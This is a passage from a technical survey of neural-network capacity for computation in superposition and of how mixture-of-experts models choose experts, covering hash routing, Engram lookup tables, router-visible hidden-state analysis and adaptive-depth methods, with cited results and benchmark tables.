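ignoring logarithms and constants. For $D = 1{,}000$, this gives about 31,600 values per layer when $s = 1$, but only about 1,200 when $s = 3$. The circuit can be very deep, with a number of layers up to any fixed power of $m$. The construction works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that satisfy the limit on active values.

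Hänni and colleagues also show that a single-layer network can compute any such circuit directly from the input, because each output can be written as a combination of ANDs. But a circuit with $L$ layers may need ANDs of up to $2^L$ inputs (32 for five layers), and the network's width grows exponentially with $L$, so computing intermediate results makes deep circuits more practical.

### Nearly quadratic capacity for chained logic

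Adler and Shavit improve on the exponent of 1.5. Their construction computes $m'$ pairwise ANDs with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, so $n$ neurons can compute about $n^2/\log^2 n$ ANDs, close to the limit of $n^2/\log n$. The outputs are exact and have the same compressed form as the inputs, so the network can feed them into another round of ANDs.

The method gives each AND its own code, a random set of neurons. Consider the AND of "capital" and France:

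1. The network reads both inputs from the compressed hidden state and sends each to the neurons in the code for this AND.
2. Each of these neurons computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, like the capital-of-France neuron described earlier.
3. The network averages over all the neurons in the code. Other ANDs share some of these neurons and may activate them by mistake, but averaging makes such errors small.
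4. The network writes the results in compressed form, and further ReLUs move values near 0 to exactly 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1.

This works well when each input takes part in few ANDs. An input such as "capital" is harder to handle because it takes part in one AND per country, so switching it on sends a signal to the codes of all those ANDs. Adler and Shavit treat an input as heavy if it appears in more than $m'^{1/4}$ ANDs. With a million ANDs, the threshold is about 32, so "capital", with 200 countries, would be heavy and "France", with 20 facts, would be light. The construction handles light, heavy and mixed pairs in separate parts of the network, and adds a gate to detect when two heavy inputs are active together.

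The near-quadratic figure holds only when very few inputs are active, and the main construction allows two. For up to $v$ active inputs, the required network size grows by a factor of about $v\,2^v \log m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. Going from two active inputs to ten increases $v\,2^v$ from 8 to 10,240, so we can conclude little from the result about a layer with dozens of active features.

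### What each estimate counts

The formulas look comparable, but they describe different objects.

| Estimate | What it counts | Growth with width $D$ | Condition on activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed active set | Independent circuits, each $d$ neurons wide and many layers deep | $D^2/(z^2d^2)$ | The same $z$ circuits stay active throughout |
| Hänni and colleagues | Values per layer of one deep Boolean circuit | $D^{1.5}/s^3$ | At most $s$ values are 1 at each layer |
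| Adler and Shavit, construction | Pairwise ANDs in one logical step | $D^2/\log^2 D$ | At most two active inputs |
| Adler and Shavit, upper limit | Pairwise ANDs in one logical step, by any method | $D^2/\log D$ | Applies even with two active inputs |

A rotation circuit with $d = 4$ uses 16 weights in each layer, or 80 over five rotations, and processes numbers that can take any value. An AND only has to identify two inputs and produces a 0 or a 1. Comparing 62,500 circuits with 31,600 Boolean values therefore doesn't show that midway choices cut capacity in half.

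On-indicators are Boolean, so the methods for logic apply to them even if the circuits they control work with continuous values. In the earlier example with 557 circuits, choosing the next circuits would take about 2,228 ANDs, one for each link. Adler and Shavit's result suggests that choosing circuits midway need not change the quadratic growth when few circuits are active. No comparable result covers the continuous values that the chosen circuits pass to one another, and these values would still accumulate errors.

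### The dispute over compressed computation

All these constructions have hand-chosen weights. An early apparent example of a network learning to compute in superposition turned out to be misleading. In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. If it had computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest, its average squared error would have been 1/12, or about 0.083. Its actual error was about 0.06, which suggested that neurons were contributing to more than one function.

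Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation for the network's advantage. The network also had a connection that carried its inputs past the neurons. Because the inputs overlapped slightly in this connection, each one leaked into the outputs for others. The neurons could lower the error by correcting this leakage, without computing extra ReLUs. The advantage shrank as the researchers reduced the leakage and disappeared when they removed it.

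After removing the connection, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also had to minimise the fourth power of the error, instead of its square, to make the network compute in superposition. One error of 1 and 100 errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but with fourth powers the single large error counts 100 times as much as the 100 small ones combined.

The resulting network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 functions. Its fourth-power loss was about 1/28 of the loss from computing half of the functions and ignoring the rest. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also gave evenly spread errors, so the even spread is not specific to an exponent of four.

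Each input to the network activates its own small set of neurons, and which neurons are active determines which function's output appears. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim showed this by taking the activation values produced by one input and placing them on the neurons belonging to another. In every pair they tried, the strongest output matched the neurons rather than the input that had produced the values.

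This settles the narrower dispute in favour of computation in superposition, at least when training penalises large errors heavily enough. It is weaker evidence about routing because the network has only one computing layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn error correction.

The training objective also affects whether a later layer could use the results. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and measured how much the features interfered when read out with the best possible linear rule. Interference was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum in networks trained with fourth powers, and 19 to 32 times the minimum in networks trained with squared error. Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features could be active before a linear rule would, in the worst case, fail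 for at least one of them. This limit was about one for squared error. For fourth powers, it rose from 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks became wider.

Random directions come within 0.05% of the minimum interference, so low interference does not prove that a network has learned a clever arrangement. All 40 published sets of feature directions that Borobia and colleagues examined, most extracted from language models, had more interference than random directions of the same number and size. Capacity estimates that assume random directions may therefore be somewhat too high for such models.

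Training may also find solutions unlike those in the theory. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one layer of 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Every neuron in the trained network read every input, with a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25, whereas each neuron in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues reads only a few inputs.

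To see how this computes an AND, take two inputs and sort the neurons into those that give both inputs the positive weight (class A), those that give both the negative weight (class C) and those that give one of each (classes B1 and B2). With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, the combination

$$4\,(A + C - B_1 - B_2)$$

is 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. With both present, for instance, A neurons output 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25 and all the others output 0. The remaining inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons.

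Newgas estimates that this dense design has lower error than the sparse one when few inputs are active. But his network had no later computing layer for errors to disturb, and the number of weights in its output layer was unlimited. In a deeper network, a neuron that reads every input would also pick up the errors of every inactive circuit. The experiment limits neurons, not weights, so it doesn't test the $D^2/d^2$ bound.

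### Signs of error correction in language models

A large language model that chains circuits in superposition should have a way to remove noise while keeping real features. It should then react more strongly to a change in the direction of one feature than to an equally large change in the direction of a random mixture of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

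Researchers rotated the hidden state at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how much the hidden state changed near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, but at some angle the change passed a threshold. They found this angle for both directions in pairs such as wealth and gender, and for mixtures of the two.

After rescaling so that each pure direction reaches the threshold at a distance of 1, let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture. The threshold lies approximately on the curve

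$$u^p + v^p = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, the curve is a circle, and a mixture has to be just as large as a pure direction. If $p > 2$, mixtures have to be larger, so the network suppresses them more. An exponent of 2 cannot single out more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, so it would not be enough for error correction in superposition.

| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Median $p$ |
|---|---|
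| Differences between prompts that contrast one concept | 2.30 |
| Feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into features | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for large downstream effects | 2.16 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.02 |
| Directions in which hidden states vary most | 1.97 |

The result for contrasting prompts held in all six models and across different layers, thresholds and measures of change, but the difference is small in practice. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect, compared with 41% larger if the two directions had completely independent thresholds.

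The true effect may be stronger, because the tested directions probably match the model's own features imperfectly. In a small denoising network with known features, the same test gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. When the directions were misaligned to a cosine similarity of about 0.8, the exponents fell to 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those in language models.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out possible explanations other than error correction. Training may make models robust to small disturbances, or later layers may pull unusual hidden states back towards familiar ones. In preliminary work, searching for directions with high exponents also found some that did not behave like features. The test supports a condition that midway routing in superposition would need, but it doesn't show that correcting an intermediate result changes which circuits run next.

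It is also unclear how close real models come to the theoretical limits. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Lucius Bushnaq reports that when early attempts split the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent parts, the number of simple parts found rarely exceeded the number of neurons in a layer. Bushnaq doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight. If Bushnaq is right, exactly how much capacity midway choices use may matter less in practice than whether a model stores a chain once or stores every combination separately.

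### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models separate storage from computation more clearly. The total number of parameters limits how many bits the model can store, while the number active for each token limits how much computation it can do on that token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total is about nine times the active number.

Experts also avoid a major source of noise, because circuits in an expert that does not run pass on no errors. Suppose a layer has ten experts, each 1,000 neurons wide, and runs one of them. With $d = 4$ and one active circuit, the parameter limit is 62,500 circuits per expert, or 625,000 in total, but each circuit shares its neurons only with circuits in the same expert.

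The drawback is that a circuit is unavailable unless the router picks its expert. If a landmark circuit has just written France, the next router has to select an expert that contains the capital-of-France circuit. With eight of 128 experts running, a random choice would include that expert only one time in 16. The router therefore has to do part of what the on-indicators do.

Experiments on stored facts support using the total parameter count to estimate capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on synthetic biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge they retained. With enough training, ordinary models stored about two bits per parameter. A model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. It therefore stored nearly nine times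 as much as an estimate of two bits per active parameter would predict.

Adding experts improves reasoning less than memory. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues increased the number of experts while keeping the number of active parameters the same, which gave the network more circuits to choose from but no more computation for each token. Performance kept rising on tasks that depend on memory but levelled off on reasoning tasks. They also proved that experts below a certain width cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts there are, although a slightly wider ordinary model can.

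In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern with other settings, varying both total and active parameters. Scores on memory benchmarks improved as total parameters increased, but reasoning performance levelled off and sometimes fell, even while the training loss kept improving. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better.

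These benchmarks do not directly measure how many circuits a model can chain in one pass. A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token, and each pass can select different experts. It can also fail at a reasoning task because it has seen too few examples, rather than because it has too few active parameters.

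## Choosing experts by token or by context

A model with many experts needs a rule for choosing which ones to run. The simplest rule is a fixed table that assigns each token to an expert, so anyone with the text and the table can look up the choice. Most models instead use a trained router, which chooses experts based on the hidden state. DeepSeek's 2026 models use a fixed rule in their first three layers and trained routers in the rest.

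### Hash routing

A hash function turns one number into another in a scrambled but repeatable way. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, used one in place of a router. If $x_t$ is the current token, $h$ is the hidden state and $E_i$ is expert $i$, the layer computes

$$y = E_{\mathrm{hash}(x_t)}(h).$$

The token alone determines which expert runs, but the expert still processes the hidden state. The word "bank" therefore always goes to the same expert, which can produce different outputs for a river bank and a central bank.

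In the main version, the hash is a table built before training. Roller and colleagues went through the vocabulary from the most frequent token to the least, and assigned each token to the expert with the least traffic so far. The table did not change during training.

They compared this with Switch, a trained router that sends each token to one expert. The models were trained on Reddit discussions and had a single layer of 64 experts. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 24 equals the uncertainty of choosing among 24 equally likely tokens.

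| What determines the expert | Perplexity on test data |
|---|---|
| No experts (an ordinary model) | 24.96 |
| Hidden state, trained router | 23.73 |
| Current token, trained router | 23.43 |
| Current token, fixed table | 23.23 |
| Previous token, fixed table | 24.22 |
| Current and previous tokens, fixed table | 24.28 |
| Position in the text, fixed table | 25.14 |
| Another model's guess at the next token | 25.09 |
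| The true next token | 1.97 |

The current token was the best basis for choosing an expert, apart from the answer itself. A trained router did better with the token than with the hidden state, and a fixed table did better still. Roller and colleagues point out that a trained router keeps reassigning tokens while each expert is still learning to process the ones it has.

The last two rows show how much information the choice of expert can carry. Picking one of 64 experts according to the true next token reveals up to six bits about that token, and perplexity falls to about 2. The entire benefit disappears when an ordinary model has to guess the token first.

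Switch beat the fixed table in some comparisons. With 16 experts in each of five layers, the best Switch model reached 22.93 and the table 23.27. Switch also did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens, but not with one of 8,008. Roller and colleagues suggest that the success of such a simple method may mean that none of the routers then in use worked particularly well.

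A model with five layers of experts also performs better when each layer has its own table. If all five use the same table, two tokens that share an expert in the first layer share an expert in every other layer, and perplexity rises from 23.27 to 23.81.

By 2024, trained routers had improved. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) reports a substantial advantage over a hash-routed model with the same total of 2 billion parameters. However, DeepSeekMoE used 0.3 billion parameters per token and the hash-routed model used 0.2 billion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the routing rule.

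Hash routing returned in much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 layers. For each token, every layer runs one shared expert and six of 384 other experts. A hash of the token's ID picks the six in the first three layers, and a trained router picks them in the other 58. The smaller V4-Flash has 43 layers and also uses hashing in the first three.

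The previous generation, DeepSeek-V3, had ordinary MLPs in its first few layers. The report's description of the architecture does not explain the change. A plausible reason is that early hidden states are still close to the token's embedding, so a trained router would have little other information to use.

### Engram's hashed lookups

Engram, the memory module described earlier, extends the table from single tokens to short phrases, and returns stored vectors instead of choosing experts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, build each lookup in four steps. For the last word of "the Milky Way", they are:

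1. Engram replaces each token with a standard form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens, "milky way", and the last three, "the milky way".
3. Eight hash functions turn each phrase into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables. This gives 16 rows in total. Two phrases may land on the same row of one table by accident, but they are unlikely to do so in all eight.
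4. It joins the 16 rows into one vector, $e$.

None of these steps uses the hidden state. The hidden state $h$ enters afterwards, through a gate:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, W_V e.$$

Here, $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trained matrices, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales a vector to length $\sqrt{d}$. If we ignore learned scaling factors, the input to $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With $d = 2{,}560$, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. A small change in the hidden state can therefore open or close the gate, but it cannot change which rows Engram fetches.

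To measure the benefit, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, 3.8 billion of them active, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from. The other had 55 and put the 5.7 billion parameters this freed into Engram tables in layers 2 and 15.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts only | Experts and Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
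| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA | Facts about often obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 |

The gains on the two tests of plain factual recall were among the smallest, although one might expect a lookup table to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that the tables do routine work that early layers would otherwise have to do. In an example they cite, an ordinary model needs about six layers to combine the separate words of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into one representation. With Engram, the hidden states at layer 5 most closely resemble those at about layer 12 of the model without it. This resemblance fits the explanation but does not show that the later layers do more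 reasoning as a result.

Tables cannot replace experts entirely. Cheng and colleagues held total size and computation fixed and got the lowest loss when they gave the tables about 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive on any one token. The loss rose above that share, and at 60% the model was only about as good as one with experts alone.

The gate also affects where the tables work best. In a 12-layer test model, a single Engram module at layer 2 lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. Layer 1 was worse, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to hidden states that do not yet contain enough context to set the gate well. Deeper layers were also worse, because by then the model had done the work that the lookup could have saved.

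Depth mattered less in tests for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 51 billion parameters in similar tables. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, the loss was between 1.541 and 1.544 wherever the team put a single lookup layer, from layer 1 to layer 25, and 1.585 without one. The team chose layer 2 partly because the computer can then load the rows from main memory while layer 1 is running.

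### How much the gate changes

Models come to depend heavily on these tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting them to zero in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lowered its PopQA score from 52.4 to 15.6. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong. When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram in their own model, it kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on a reading test whose answers are in the text. Both experiments remove something the model was trained to use, so part of the damage may come from the disruption itself.

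Chen and colleagues also recorded how widely the gate varies for a single table row. They measured the gate's strength as the sum of the squares of its four values, one for each parallel branch of the hidden state. For the row in layer 15 that serves the phrase "a good", the strength was 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason". For a typical row in layer 15, the strength at the 90th percentile of its uses was 4.3 times the strength at the 10th percentile. In layer 2, the ratio was 2.0, which suggests that context affects the gate more in deeper layers.

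This variation is useful for compression. Chen and colleagues store a coarse version of every row in fast memory and finer corrections in slower memory. For each lookup, the system reads the coarse row, computes the gate from it and the hidden state, and fetches the corrections only when the gate makes the row important enough. Gates computed from coarse rows have a correlation of at least 0.989 with those computed from full-precision rows. Reading an average of 1.5 bits per stored number lowers the PopQA score by about one point. The hidden state thus determines how much of a row the system reads, although the tokens still determine which row.

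### Lngram, with addresses from hidden states

Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) object in *Lngram* that Engram's addresses depend on how a tokenizer splits text, and that images often have no token numbers. Their module computes the address from hidden states instead.

Lngram multiplies the normalised hidden state by a trained matrix and turns each entry of the result into a bit, 1 if the entry is positive and 0 if not. Each group of four bits forms a number from 0 to 15. The module then combines the numbers that the same group produced at the last two or three positions into an address. If a group gave 5 at the previous position and gives 3 at the current one, the address within that group's part of the two-position table is

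$$5 + 16 \times 3 = 53.$$

If a change to the hidden state flips the lowest bit at the current position, the 3 becomes a 2 and the address becomes 37. Lngram then fetches a different row, whereas the same change in Engram would only rescale the row it fetches.

Training is harder as a result. A slight change to the hidden state usually flips no bits, so the address stays the same and the gradient is zero. Zheng and colleagues approximate the missing gradient by comparing the rows the module would fetch with a bit set to 0 and with it set to 1.

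In models with 2 billion parameters, Lngram raised the average score on five benchmarks by 1.41 percentage points over a model with experts alone and by 0.62 points over Engram. This lead is small, and so are the models. A practical drawback is that the system cannot fetch the rows in advance, because the address does not exist until the model reaches that layer.

### How closely trained routers follow the token

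A trained router could learn to imitate a fixed table. In 2024, Xue and colleagues reported that in OpenMoE, a family of open language models, a token tended to go to the same experts whatever text surrounded it. They called this "context-independent specialization". If all trained routers behaved this way, a table with one entry per token would predict most of the route.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found a different pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They compared the experts chosen for the word "apple" in everyday and programming contexts, and for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. The experts chosen in the two contexts largely overlapped in the first layer but less so in later layers. Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE's result came from insufficient training, although they did not train a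 model to check.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports a similar case in a custom model with about 80 million parameters. In that model, 86% of the experts used for "bank" differed between "muddy river bank" and "the central bank". These few examples show that routing is not always independent of context, but they don't establish how often context changes the choice of experts.

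The early overlap occurs because the first router receives something close to the token's embedding, which is the same in every sentence. A router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so similar hidden states receive similar scores. Each successive attention layer adds more information from the surrounding text. The pattern also fits DeepSeek's decision to use hashing in only the first three layers.

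Dependence on context does not grow steadily with depth. Wang and colleagues found that the last layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for prompts on unrelated subjects. When they kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those the model had used most on a single handwritten paragraph, its loss on prompts from four subjects rose by less than 10%. The same cut did much more damage on the answers that followed the prompts.

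Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens because gpt-oss begins its answers with the same few formatting tokens. If the last layers are already preparing those tokens, their hidden states will be similar whatever the prompt. An instruction-following model without this style of reasoning showed no comparable effect. Routing at the end of a network may therefore depend more on the upcoming output than on the input.

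The prompt also does little to predict which experts the model will use for its answer. Wang and colleagues tested Ling-mini, another open model, on pairs of prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model used its experts in nearly the same proportions while reading both prompts in a pair. Once it began to write, its routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing of the prompts did not show which would happen. This is to be expected if the route depends on tokens that the model has yet to write.

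### The same token in reasoning models

Models that write out long chains of reasoning allow a stricter comparison, because the same marker tokens recur in every answer. In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 64 attempts at each problem and compared the experts that ran as the model produced a given marker.

In a Qwen model, the token that ends an answer took similar routes across attempts at the same problem. Across ten problems, less than 5% of an attempt's nearest neighbours by routing were attempts at a different problem. In gpt-oss, the routes of the marker that opens the final answer separated by reasoning effort (low, medium or high), with less than 1% mixing between levels.

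These comparisons hold fixed the token the model is producing, not the one it has just read. When a Qwen model ends its answer, the last token it has read may differ between problems, and a fixed table could assign different experts as a result. The gpt-oss marker is more convincing because it is three tokens long, so when the model produces the second and third tokens, it has just read the same token in every attempt.

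Attempts that reach the same result also tend to have similar routes near the final answer. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* uses this to choose among the 64 attempts without comparing their answers, by picking the attempt whose route has the most similar neighbours. This gave 73.9% accuracy on mathematics and science questions, compared with 73.6% for a majority vote on the answers. Like a vote, the method fails when many attempts reach the same wrong answer.

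These results, like the colon token's different routes described earlier, show that routing depends on context, but they don't show that the network decides its route midway. Testing whether it does requires examining how one layer's hidden state leads to the next layer's choice of experts.

### Control and content

Ye and colleagues did this in six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters, using the exact split described earlier. They call the part of the hidden state that determines a router's scores router-visible, or control, and the rest router-blind, or content.

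Suppose a hidden state is (3, 1, 5), and a router uses the first entry as the score for expert 1 and the second as the score for expert 2. The visible part is (3, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Expert 1 runs because 3 is larger than 1, and it would run whatever the third entry was.

In a real model, the router's directions do not line up with single entries. If $R$ is the matrix of router weights, a singular value decomposition gives a matrix $V$ whose columns are perpendicular directions that together cover everything the router responds to. The two parts are then

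$$h_{\text{vis}} = V V^\top h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = h - h_{\text{vis}}.$$

The number of independent directions in the hidden state that affect the choice of experts can't exceed the number of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and 2,048 entries in its hidden state, so at least 1,920 independent directions have no effect on the choice at a given layer.

The chosen expert processes both the control and the content, so the content could affect later routing. Suppose that expert 1 adds the third entry to the second, turning (3, 1, 5) into (3, 6, 5), and that the next router also uses the first two entries as its scores. Expert 2 then runs, because 6 is greater than 3. If the third entry had been 1 instead of 5, the first router would still have chosen expert 1, but the result would have been (3, 2, 1) and expert 1 would have run again.

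To test whether trained models work this way, Ye and colleagues used probes, the small classifiers mentioned earlier, to predict the highest-scoring expert from each part.

| Information given to the probe | Accuracy for this layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | About 99% | About 35% |
| Blind part | About 67% | About 65–75% |

The 99% is expected, because the visible part determines the scores. The other column is more informative. It shows that the visible part predicts the next layer's choice poorly, while the part that the current router ignores predicts it much better. Ye and colleagues conclude that each layer's experts turn content into the control signal for the next layer. If so, each layer prepares the next layer's choice, and the route is dynamically decided.

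Ye and colleagues found information about the text's language and each token's identity and position mainly in the blind part. The difference between the parts was greatest in the middle layers. Routers in those layers therefore make little direct use of token identity, which agrees with the experiments on "apple".

### What the probes leave open

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. In the table, the blind part predicts the current layer's expert about 67% of the time, even though it cannot influence that choice. Both parts come from the same text, so each contains clues about the other. Some of the 65–75% accuracy for the next layer could come from the same kind of correlation.

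The blind part could also determine the next choice even if the current experts contributed nothing. In the small example, if the next router used the first and third entries of the original state, (3, 1, 5), instead of the first two, it would give scores of 3 and 5 and choose expert 2, whether or not expert 1 had added anything. The information behind that choice would already have been in the state, perhaps since the token's embedding, and the next router would be the first to use it. The information could also come from the attention layer between the two routers.

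As further evidence, Ye and colleagues report that the blind part changes little between neighbouring layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75–0.90, while the visible part changes much more. They take this to mean that layers keep rewriting the control signal while content accumulates. But geometry alone produces much of this contrast. If two routers used unrelated random sets of 128 directions out of 2,048, even an unchanged hidden state would have a similarity of about 0.06 between its visible parts and 0.94 between its blind parts.

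An intervention could show whether the experts' output affects the next layer's choice of experts. A researcher could keep the visible part of a hidden state and replace the blind part with one from another text, so that the same experts run on different content. If the next layer's choice changed, the researcher could repeat the test but pass on only the change in the experts' output, leaving the rest of the hidden state as it was. Any change in the next layer's choice would then have to come from the experts. Ye and colleagues propose such manipulations for steering models but leave open how they would affect later behaviour.

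Routers put most weight on entries of the hidden state that are already large, which might offer a shortcut for predicting routes. A probe that received only the largest 2% of entries, about 40 numbers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, predicted the top expert correctly 47–61% of the time in the layers tested, compared with 1–3% for a random 2%.

### Expert paths

A series of expert choices can make finer distinctions than a single choice among 32 experts. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert at each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. They call each sequence of nine experts an expert path, and there are $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, possible paths.

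Tokens that took the same path often had related meanings but different spellings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and *grasa*, the Spanish word for fat. Individual experts respond to many unrelated things, so Ye and colleagues propose the path as the natural unit for interpreting these models.

They traced this pattern to the visible part by grouping tokens differently. At each of the nine layers, they sorted the visible parts into 32 clusters, then grouped the tokens that shared a cluster at every layer. They did the same with the blind parts. Samples of ten tokens from a group contained an average of 4.3 different tokens when the groups came from the visible part and 1.1 when they came from the blind part, so the blind part mostly grouped repeated uses of one word.

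Even when paths follow meaning, a later choice may not depend on an earlier one. The same paths could arise if the model had computed the meaning by layer 7 and nine routers each responded to a different aspect of it.

### Loading experts early

Predicting experts also helps when a large model doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory. Some systems then keep most experts in the computer's main memory and fetch them when needed. If a system can predict which experts a layer will use, it can fetch them while earlier layers are still running, which is called prefetching.

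Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the eight experts for one layer take up about 75 megabytes and need 3 milliseconds to cross a link that carries 25 gigabytes per second. Over 48 layers, the transfers take about 145 milliseconds per token if the system waits for each layer's router before fetching any of that layer's experts.

A simple predictor applies the next layer's router to the current hidden state. This can work if the layer in between adds little in the directions the router uses. A trained probe is another option. If it identified each of the eight experts correctly 70% of the time, an average of 5.6 would be ready, and fetching the others late would slow the system without changing its output. Ye and colleagues measured only the top expert, so 70% for all eight is an assumption.

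Prefetching is a practical form of the prediction test, but a predictor that works one layer ahead can use the results of all the earlier layers. It could therefore be accurate even if the network makes a fresh decision at every layer. Accurate prediction many layers ahead would be better evidence of input-determined routing.

Addresses that depend only on tokens do not need to be predicted. Cheng and colleagues put an Engram table with 100 billion parameters in main memory and attached it to the second layer of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. Speed fell by 2.8%, from 6,316 to 6,140 tokens per second. However, when generating text, a model does not know its next token until the previous pass has finished, so the system has only the running time of layer 1 to fetch the rows for a table at layer 2.

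*DeepSeek-V4* describes a method called Anticipatory Routing, which chooses experts in advance during training to deal with sudden jumps in the training loss. Some steps before the model trains on a batch of text, the system runs the model on that batch and saves the routers' choices of experts. The updated model then uses the saved choices when it trains on the batch, instead of making new ones.

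During that later run, changing a hidden state cannot change the route, so the intervention test shows no dependence. Yet obtaining the route took a full run of an earlier version of the model, which is about as much computation as predicting a route can take. The method slows training by about 20% while it is active, so DeepSeek turns it on only for a while after the loss jumps. DeepSeek reports that the method does not harm the model's performance, so the experts can evidently learn from slightly outdated choices.

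## Networks that decide how many layers to run

An expert router chooses which subnetworks process a token, but the token still passes through every layer. Adaptive-depth methods vary the number of layers, usually to save computation on easy inputs. These methods differ in how much the network computes before choosing.

### When the network decides

| Time of the decision | Examples | What the choice depends on |
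|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, from the prompt | FiRST | The prompt and the hidden states from reading it |
| Once, from an early state | One version of Mixture-of-Recursions | The token's hidden state before the first pass |
| Again at each layer or pass | Early exit, Mixture-of-Depths, HeRo, most looped models | Every earlier result that reaches the router |

Lin and colleagues classify FiRST as a method that routes whole prompts, unlike FlexiDepth, which routes each token separately. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design by Bae and colleagues, sends tokens through one shared block a variable number of times. In one version, a router uses each token's state to assign it a fixed number of passes. In another, a router ranks the tokens before every pass, and only the highest-ranked ones continue.

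Choosing the number of layers once, early on, works only if the network's early state contains information about how much computation the input needs. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds a representation of problem difficulty in the shallow layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so a rough early estimate seems possible. But for some problems, such as following the chain of numbered cells described earlier until one is empty, the number of steps becomes clear only as the network solves them.

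### Adding up halting probabilities

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network learn when to stop. The network applies the same update to its state again and again, and after each step a halting unit computes a score between 0 and 1 from the current state. The procedure is:

1. Run one step and compute the score.
2. Add the score to a running total.
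3. Stop once the total reaches 0.99, or after a fixed maximum of 100 steps.
4. Output a weighted average of the results of all the steps. Each step's weight is its score, except that the last step gets whatever is needed to bring the total to 1.

A network that decides how many layers to run tends to compute for as long as it can unless training includes a penalty for each step. The results are sensitive to the size of this penalty, which the designer has to choose by hand.

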